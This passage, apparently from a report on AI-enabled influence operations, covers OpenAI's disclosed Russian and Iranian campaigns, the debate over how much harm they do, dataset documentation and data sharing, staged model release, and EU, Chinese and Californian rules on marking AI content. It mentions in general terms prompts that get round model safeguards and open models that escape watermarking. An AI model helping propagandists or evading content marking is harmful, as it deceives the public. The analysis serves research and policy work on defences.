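Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* reported two operations that went further. The Russian one, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", worked across Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that it was the first Category 5 operation OpenAI had disrupted.

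The operation's greatest success depended little on mass-produced text. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Bandera is a hero to some Ukrainian nationalists, but many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested an entry ban for people who support Bandera.

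The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors. Linvill, who directs a media forensics centre at Clemson University and took part in the DCWeekly study, told NPR that this shortcut "helped get them caught". The reports described the operation in its members' own words, which makes them far more informative than stylistic traces in published posts. But the reports are unreliable, since people who report to a boss have reason to exaggerate, and OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with.

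The same operation ran a self-styled research centre, whose employees in Latin America apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by those employees. But ChatGPT helped produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims in these spread widely enough for officials to deny them.

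The Iranian operation relied much more on the model's prose. It invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their long articles and write pitches to editors. Six or seven articles appeared each month between July 2025 and October 2026. One competent writer could manage that without help, so the operators gained fluent English more than volume. Linvill thought that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to produce text that legitimate outlets would publish.

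One of those outlets had nearly two million Facebook followers, but follower count is a poor measure of how many people read the articles. The operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which attracted few likes, views or replies. OpenAI concluded that campaigns aimed at established media had reached more people than those that depended on fake accounts.

### Other ways operations come to light

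Style can sometimes suggest that a text is machine-written. OpenAI named one operation "Nine—emdash line" because its posts discussed China's "nine-dash line" claims in the South China Sea and contained the long dashes that ChatGPT often uses. These dashes are poor evidence, though, since plenty of people use them too.

Outsiders have also corrected OpenAI. In October 2024 the company put Stop News in Category 3, largely because the operation seemed to have "information partnerships" with British websites. Stop News had exaggerated its own importance, and OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that the partnerships were likely fictional after research by independent investigators and VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online.

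This is a reason to read all ratings of reach with some care. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how harmful the misuse of its product appears. It was itself a target in one case, in which accounts linked to "Tech and Tariffs" spread false claims that ChatGPT user data had been compromised, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). In its favour, OpenAI was willing to publish a Category 5 case, and its reports are detailed enough for other people to check some of the claims.

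### Is the threat overstated?

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in 2023 that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. Their main point was that the supply of false stories has never been the limiting factor. They argued that there was already more misinformation online than anyone could read and that most people pay little attention to it, so making it cheaper to produce has little effect.

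Much of the evidence from the case reports suggests that generating more text does not by itself win an audience. A typical tweet from STORM-2035 got a few hundred views and no shares (OpenAI, 2025). In Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, some posts by fake accounts received replies only from other fake accounts in the same network, according to a report carried by LAist in 2024. Operations that did reach an audience did so by using the existing audience of an editor, a school or a politician.

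The DCWeekly and "Bogus Bylines" cases limit how far this argument goes. A model helped DCWeekly publish more without becoming less persuasive, and helped the "Bogus Bylines" operation get past editors. If writing well in a foreign language used to be an obstacle for propagandists, models have removed it, and the low view counts of spam accounts don't show the consequences.

Jason Lucas and colleagues objected in 2024 that the averages hide a "long tail" of particular settings where the risk is greater. Small languages are an obvious candidate, because platforms tend to have fewer moderators and weaker software for them. Lucas also co-wrote *Beyond Speculation*, whose figures for individual languages might seem to offer a test of this.

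The detectors flagged 4.7% of the Polish posts in MultiClaim and 4.2% of the French ones, far above the overall share. In a collection of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, they flagged over 10% of the French posts but under 0.5% of those in Hebrew, Hindi and Arabic. Macko and colleagues conclude that protection should focus on languages such as Polish and French.

Their method makes that conclusion doubtful. One of the two detectors wrongly flagged more than 10% of human texts in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian, so they disregarded its most confident verdicts in those languages. This was sensible, but it lowers the figures for those four. They would have kept those verdicts for a language in which the detector wrongly flagged, say, 6% of human texts, so the high figures for Polish and French could include many mistakes. Polish and French are not small languages in any case. The long-tail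 argument is mostly about languages with fewer than 1,000 posts in MultiClaim, which have no published estimate.

The evidence for local contests is slightly better. "Dark Clark" worked on politics in Argentina and Bolivia and on individual schools in Peru. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *An old dog with no new tricks* (2026) found that another operation, Matryoshka, targeted regional elections in Germany, and that weaknesses in its methods could help people detect it in future elections. Operators do pick small targets, but neither case shows that machine-written text changed a result.

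A post with a small audience can matter more in a local election than in a national one, where 250 views are negligible. If all 250 viewers lived in Ellery County and one in ten stayed at home because they thought the polls had closed, 25 votes would be lost, enough to decide a close council seat. The reported view counts do not show where the viewers live, so they cannot be used to tell how often this happens.

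The sceptics seem right about bulk posting from fake accounts, the use of language models that people first worried about. Their case is weaker for planted articles and largely untested for small languages. Measuring whether anyone changed their mind would settle most of the argument, but none of these reports did so. Their figures for views, followers and published articles show only exposure.

### The operations nobody caught

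The case reports cover only operations that someone discovered, and how investigators find operations affects which ones are reported. OpenAI, for example, can ban accounts that use ChatGPT, but it has no records of a propagandist who runs an open-weight model privately. It would notice such an operation only if its members also used ChatGPT for something else or if another organisation passed on a tip.

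Operations missing from the reports could be more effective than the known ones, since careful operators are harder to catch. They could also be less effective, since an operation that reaches a large audience attracts journalists and fact-checkers, while one that reaches nobody may go unnoticed for years. The reports cannot show which effect is larger.

Exposed cases can also mislead about which tools propagandists use. Suppose 50 operations used a commercial chatbot and 50 used a private model, and investigators caught 20 of the first group and two of the second. Anyone who counted only the exposed cases would conclude that about nine in ten operations depended on a commercial chatbot, and that banning accounts could stop nearly all of them.

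## What is asked of dataset builders and developers

OpenAI can ban a propagandist's account because its terms of use forbid covert influence operations. Such terms are company policy, which the company can change when it likes. Other demands on dataset builders and developers come from professional norms, voluntary codes and law, which differ mainly in the consequences of ignoring them.

| Kind of rule | Example | Applies to | Cost of ignoring it |
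|---|---|---|---|
| Professional norm | Documenting a dataset | Researchers | Reviewers or colleagues may object |
| Company policy | A chatbot's ban on influence operations | The company's users | Losing the account |
| Voluntary code | The EU's Code of Practice on marking AI content | Organisations that sign it | Having to show compliance with the law in another way |
| Law | Article 50 of the EU's AI Act | Companies that supply AI systems or use them professionally | A fine |

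### Documenting a dataset

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, in *Datasheets for Datasets*, that every dataset should come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. In it, the builders answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, what it should and should not be used for, and how it will be distributed and maintained. In the same year Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets. A data statement describes the language variety of the texts, who wrote them and in what situation, and who labelled them. One of Bender and Friedman's two worked examples was a collection of tweets labelled for hate speech.

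This kind of record could have exposed several of the failures described earlier. Su, Cardie and Nakov's falsity detector missed nearly all machine-written fakes because every real article in its training data was machine-written, which a datasheet would show. A moderator who knew who had labelled a set of tweets would know to test for misjudgements of African American English, though the record would not remove them. But both proposals predate ChatGPT, and neither specifically covers the model version, prompt and sampling settings used to generate a text. Builders of datasets for origin detectors need to add these, since Dubois and colleagues ruined a detector's performance by changing only the sampling settings.

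In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that a huge collection of web pages does not represent everyone, because some groups write far more online than others and harassment drives some people away. Filtering can make this worse. Deleting every page that contains a word from a list of obscenities also deletes pages where gay and transgender people use some of those words about themselves. They recommended that dataset builders choose texts deliberately, budget for documentation from the start, and collect no more than they can document.

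An audit of C4 by Jesse Dodge and colleagues later that year supported the point about filtering. C4 is a large web collection filtered with such a list, and they estimated that the filter had removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in white American English. They used software to guess the dialect, so the figures are uncertain, but guessing errors alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

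In 2023 Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that removing toxic pages from a model's training data made the model less likely to write toxic text but also worse at identifying it. A developer who wants a classifier to detect hateful text therefore needs to keep some in its training data. This is consistent with *Stochastic Parrots*, which asks builders to know what is in their datasets but does not require them to exclude everything unpleasant.

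### How many builders comply

The best evidence on compliance comes from Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets and models. It gives builders a template for a "dataset card", which contains much the same information as a datasheet. Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou analysed 7,433 of these cards in 2024. Of the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets that nobody had downloaded. Builders wrote the least in the section on risks and limitations, although it is probably the one that a moderator needs most.

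Licences often go missing too. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers led by Longpre, traced more than 1,800 text datasets to their origins. It found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them, and that more than half of the licences the sites did give were wrong. If a builder allows only research use, people who download the dataset from such a site may therefore never see that condition.

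Neither audit reported separately on datasets of machine text, disinformation or hate. Both mainly checked whether information was present, but a completed form can still be wrong or vague.

Conferences have some power to enforce the norm. Since 2022, the main language technology conferences have had authors complete a checklist stating whether they documented the languages and groups in their data and reported who the annotators were. Authors can answer "no" and explain why.

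The AI Act now requires some of the same information from developers of general-purpose models, who must publish a summary of their training data using a template from the European Commission. Checking whether a classifier penalises gay users or speakers of a dialect may require data on sexual orientation or ethnicity, which European law restricts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets developers and professional users of AI systems process such data where strictly necessary to find and correct harmful biases, subject to safeguards.

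### Sharing hateful and false text

Training or testing a detector requires examples of what it should catch. Publishing collections such as ToxiGen, or the fake news articles that Wang, Koneru and colleagues generated, helps other researchers build detectors and check published results. But it also gives propagandists ready-made material, a way to practise evading detection, and data for training a model to produce more.

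The ready-made material is probably the smallest of these dangers. Huang and colleagues' models could generate a misleading article for about 1.5 US cents, so a propagandist gains little from existing articles on subjects someone else chose. A prompt that reliably gets round a model's safeguards is more useful to a propagandist, because it works on any subject until the developer fixes the model. A dataset that lets someone retrain a model into a specialised hate generator with a few lines of code may be worse still, because the developer can't fix a copy that someone else has downloaded.

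Builders have tried several kinds of restriction:

- **Gated access.** The builders of ToxiGen ask people to complete a form before they download it. A gate discourages casual misuse and leaves a record of who has the data. But someone has to read the applications, a liar can pass, and one approved user can leak a copy. Gating has a useful side effect, because it makes it less likely that test texts end up in the training data of the models under test.
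- **Licences.** A builder can allow research and forbid other uses. This binds universities and companies, which have lawyers and reputations. It is unlikely to deter a covert operator, and the licence may get lost on the way.
- **Withheld prompts.** A builder can publish the generated texts and keep back the instructions that produced them. This protects the more dangerous part, but nobody else can then repeat the experiment with a newer model or see whether an odd instruction gave the texts an obvious style.

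Withholding prompts conflicts with thorough documentation. A reasonable compromise is to publish the types of prompt and all the sampling settings, and to give the exact wording to researchers who apply for it. For tests of ordinary text, such as machine-written restaurant reviews, there is no reason to withhold anything.

Collections of real posts raise a different problem, because the people who wrote them never agreed to take part. Many researchers have shared only the identification numbers of tweets, so that a deleted tweet also disappears from the dataset. This respects the writer's choice but damages the collection. If moderators remove the worst abuse first, a researcher who downloads the posts two years later gets a milder set than the original paper used, and a detector's results on the two sets are not comparable. Generated text avoids the privacy problem, which is one reason dataset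 builders use it.

### Staged and open release

Model developers face a larger version of the same choice. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the full model for fear that people would use it to generate deceptive or abusive text at scale. It released a version with 124 million parameters that month, larger ones in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. Between releases, OpenAI and its partners studied how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse and published a detector that recognised the largest model's text with about 95% accuracy.

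Zellers and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from Grover, which was the same size as GPT-2. Their best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself, so they argued that if developers kept their generators private, defenders would have little protection against an adversary who built one anyway. An adversary could realistically do so. In August 2019, two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full GPT-2, three months before OpenAI released the original. Even so, Zellers and colleagues at first gave the largest Grover only to researchers who applied for it, then made it public that September.

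Neither position fits the present very well. Staged release can still provide time to prepare for a model with abilities that no public model has. But public models can already write a plausible news story or a hundred hostile comments. A propagandist refused by one company can download a competent model from another, so delaying a new chatbot would do little to protect readers from machine-written propaganda.

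The argument from Grover has weakened somewhat for a different reason. Detector companies no longer need a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, to recognise its text. Pangram, for example, trains on output from closed models. A company can give defenders the output they need while keeping the weights private and banning abusers. Open weights help likelihood tests, but they also help propagandists, who can retrain an open model on private examples to give it a style that no detector company has sampled.

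A developer can release a private model later but cannot recall a model's weights once they are published. Publishing a detector alongside the model is only a temporary defence, because detectors become outdated, as the old RoBERTa detector in Jabarian and Imas's test had.

### Usage policies

Most large developers forbid the harmful uses that this technology makes easier. OpenAI and Anthropic both ban influence operations and hateful content. Meta forbids users of its open-weight Llama models from creating or promoting disinformation with them and from passing off their output as human-written.

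The wording is similar, but enforcement is very different. OpenAI can close a ChatGPT account, but Meta cannot see what someone does with a copy of Llama on a private machine. Meta could sue a user who broke the licence if it could identify them. Some other open-weight models come with standard software licences that do not restrict use.

Enforcement also has drawbacks. To look for misuse, developers have to analyse what users write, including the drafts of journalists and activists. Automatic refusals also hinder people who build detectors, as Becker and colleagues found when they repeated the HateBench study. Refusals make abuse harder, but they also mean that the available training data come mainly from models that comply. A developer could give approved researchers an account without the usual refusals, but would then have to decide whom to approve.

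### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act puts separate duties on providers, the companies that develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, the people and organisations that use the systems professionally. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, requires providers to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to make the output detectable as artificial. The method must be effective, reliable, robust and compatible with other methods, as far as technically feasible. The duty does not apply to standard editing or to systems that do not substantially alter the user's input.

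Deployers must tell readers when a model has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public on a matter of public interest. They are exempt if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) explain these terms. Public interest covers subjects such as politics, public health and consumer safety, at local as well as national level. The rule does not cover a novel, or a news summary that only the person who requested it can see. Human review must examine the substance of a text and at least check its facts. A spellcheck or a review by another AI system does not count, and the exemption no longer applies if a model makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. The Commission approved the wording on 20 July but left formal adoption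 until every translation was ready (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

If the fictional Ellery County were in the EU, the rules for deployers would work roughly like this:

| Text | Label required? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A news site automatically publishes a model's report on turnout | Yes | Nobody reviewed it |
| An editor checks the same report, and the publisher takes responsibility | No | Editorial exemption |
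| A paid operator posts a model's false notice about polling hours | Yes | Professional use on a matter of public interest |
| A resident posts the same notice in a personal capacity | No | The Act does not cover private use |
| A campaign worker types a false notice by hand | No | No AI system was involved |

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* excludes private use. A person who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional.

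As the table shows, Article 50 concerns the origin of content. Whether the content is true matters only for the exemption, because the review it requires has to include a fact-check. Under the guidelines, publishers who use the exemption should also make public who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them. That should be awkward for a covert operation, although one with a front organisation, like the International Burke Institute, could name that organisation.

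These duties began on 2 August 2026. Under a new paragraph 4 of Article 111, the European Union gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking the output of systems that were already on the market. Deployers got no extra time. Text generated before 2 August needs no label.

National authorities are the main enforcers. The Commission's AI Office handles systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, which should include ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It can also impose daily penalties on a company that fails to carry out its decisions. Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

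### The Code of Practice

The Code of Practice explains how to mark a text, which the law does not do. It was announced on 10 June 2026 in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Six independent experts led the drafting, with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Signing is voluntary and gives signatories a simpler way to show that they obey the law, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive proof of compliance (European Commission, 2026).

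Signatories have to mark most content with both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text cannot carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and only if it is longer than 200 tokens. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting, said that watermarking harms quality only in very short texts and that the drafters had discussed the threshold with major providers (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). Providers may also keep a log of outputs, the defence that Krishna and colleagues proposed, but a log alone does not satisfy the Code.

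The threshold leaves out most social media posts. The invented notice about the polls closing at noon has about 20 tokens. If an operator asked a chatbot for 30 such notices in one reply, the long text would carry a watermark, but each notice, posted separately, would be too short to test.

Access to the checkers is another weak point. Under the guidelines, providers must make detection available to people who may be exposed to the content. Without this, they do not meet their duty to mark it. The Code, however, lets providers restrict the checker for text to verified experts because its results are less reliable. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this. A voter who doubts a long article about the county's polling stations therefore cannot run the check and has to ask a journalist or fact-checker.

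Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two further conditions. Checking must normally be free, although a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for unusually heavy use. By 2 February 2027, providers must also make their watermark checkers work together, so that nobody has to try each company's tool separately. For text, this could matter more than a small gain in accuracy, because a moderator rarely knows which model may have produced it.

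By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, including 56 that signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list. These three must still obey Article 50 for systems they offer in the EU, but they have to show compliance in some other way and may get more questions from regulators. Few of the deployers are news sites, perhaps because publishers expect to use the editorial exemption. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that media companies that sign can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for the exemption.

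So far there is little evidence of how well companies keep the commitments they sign. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that there are no widely accepted benchmarks yet, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. Neither Article 50 nor the guidelines' definitions of "effective" and "robust" set a minimum detection rate. A watermark that checkers find in 17% of edited passages, the rate in OpenAI's own test, may therefore be lawful if nothing much better is feasible. For deployers, Freshfields notes that publishers must document their review process but need not record each review. An inspector could therefore confirm that a newsroom has a procedure but be unable to tell whether anyone read a particular article.

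Evidence from image generators suggests that voluntary marking was patchy before the law applied. Bram Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators in 2025 and found adequate marking in only a minority. The transition period for older systems has only just ended, so it is too early to say how much the law has affected marking.

### China and California

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025, eleven months before the EU's, and go further in several ways. California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, does not cover text.

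| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers text? | Yes | Yes | No: images, video and audio only |
| Hidden mark | Yes; for plain text, a watermark under the Code | Yes, in a file's metadata; watermarks encouraged | Yes |
| Visible label | On unreviewed public-interest text and on deepfakes | On output of chatbots, writing tools and other listed services | Providers must offer users the option |
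| Small providers | Covered, with lighter terms in the Code | Covered | Exempt up to a million monthly users |
| Start | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for marking by existing systems | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026, after a postponement |

In China, a chatbot's text needs a visible note at the beginning, the end or a suitable point in between, or a notice in the interface around it. A user can ask for text without the note but then becomes responsible for labelling it, and the provider must keep a record of the request for at least six months. The hidden mark is less useful for text than the EU's watermark because it is stored in the file's metadata, which is lost when someone copies the words into a post.

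China also requires social media platforms to label generated posts. A platform must label a post as generated if it finds the hidden mark, and as possibly generated if the user declares it as generated. If there is neither a mark nor a declaration but the platform finds other signs of generation, it must label the post as suspected.

This last category makes origin detectors part of the law, along with their base-rate problem. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a million posts, marks and declarations have already identified half of the 20,000 machine-written ones. A detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 9,000 of the other 10,000, along with 9,800 human-written posts, so more than half of the "suspected" labels would be wrong. As marking improves, unmarked machine text becomes rarer and a larger share of "suspected" labels will be wrong.

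The EU has no equivalent for text. Platforms that only host other people's posts are generally not deployers, as Garina explains. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, lists prominent labels among the steps very large platforms may take against deceptive content, but the provision, as quoted in the guidelines, covers images, audio and video.

An older California law applies to some text. Since 2019 it has banned using an automated account to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote or sell something. The law regulates the account and its purpose, so it probably doesn't cover an operator who pastes a chatbot's text into posts by hand.

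### Objections to mandatory marking

The most obvious complaint about the duty on deployers is that propagandists will not label their posts. This is surely right, because an operator who already lies about who runs an account will not be deterred by a labelling rule. However, a breach could give authorities another reason to act against a front company inside the EU.

The duty on providers is harder to avoid, because a watermark doesn't depend on the user's cooperation. Watermarks could catch careless operators, but only where companies apply them. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text by default only for users in the EU, although the Commission says the Act also covers providers outside the EU if people use the output in the EU. It seems doubtful that OpenAI's approach satisfies that rule, and a regulator or court may have to decide.

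Open models are a more serious gap, since anyone can run one without a watermark. The law applies to AI systems, such as chatbots, but a developer may publish only the model inside one. The Code merely encourages model developers to build in a watermark that others can use. For open-source products, the documentation need only advise users not to remove metadata marks. The rules are least effective against people with the strongest reason to hide their use of AI, though defenders can reply that marking still covers most ordinary use of popular chatbots.

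Small companies worry about cost. Adding a watermark is cheap. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's adds no tokens, delay or charge, and small firms can use Google's published software. Running a checker, testing it and keeping records for regulators are more expensive. The Code's lighter terms reduce some of these costs, and a small provider can buy a marking service. California exempts firms below its threshold of a million monthly users, but a propagandist could then choose one of those providers.

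The free speech objection is that labels and marks will lead platforms to hide or remove lawful posts. Article 50 requires disclosure but not deletion, and it does not apply to private individuals. But a platform could still rank marked text lower. That would affect people who write in a second language and use a model to translate or polish their posts, even though nothing they say is false. The 200-token threshold happens to protect many of them. A stronger safeguard would be a rule that a mark alone is never grounds for removal, with a way to appeal.

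The editorial exemption may reduce the harm that labels do to accurate reporting. Altay and Gilardi found that readers take "AI-generated" to mean that no journalist was involved, so they distrust even true headlines. Under Article 50, a label on a news article should usually mean roughly that, because a publisher who has checked a machine-written article does not have to label it. A missing label is much harder to interpret, because a person may have written the text, an editor may have checked a machine's draft, or the publisher may have broken the law.
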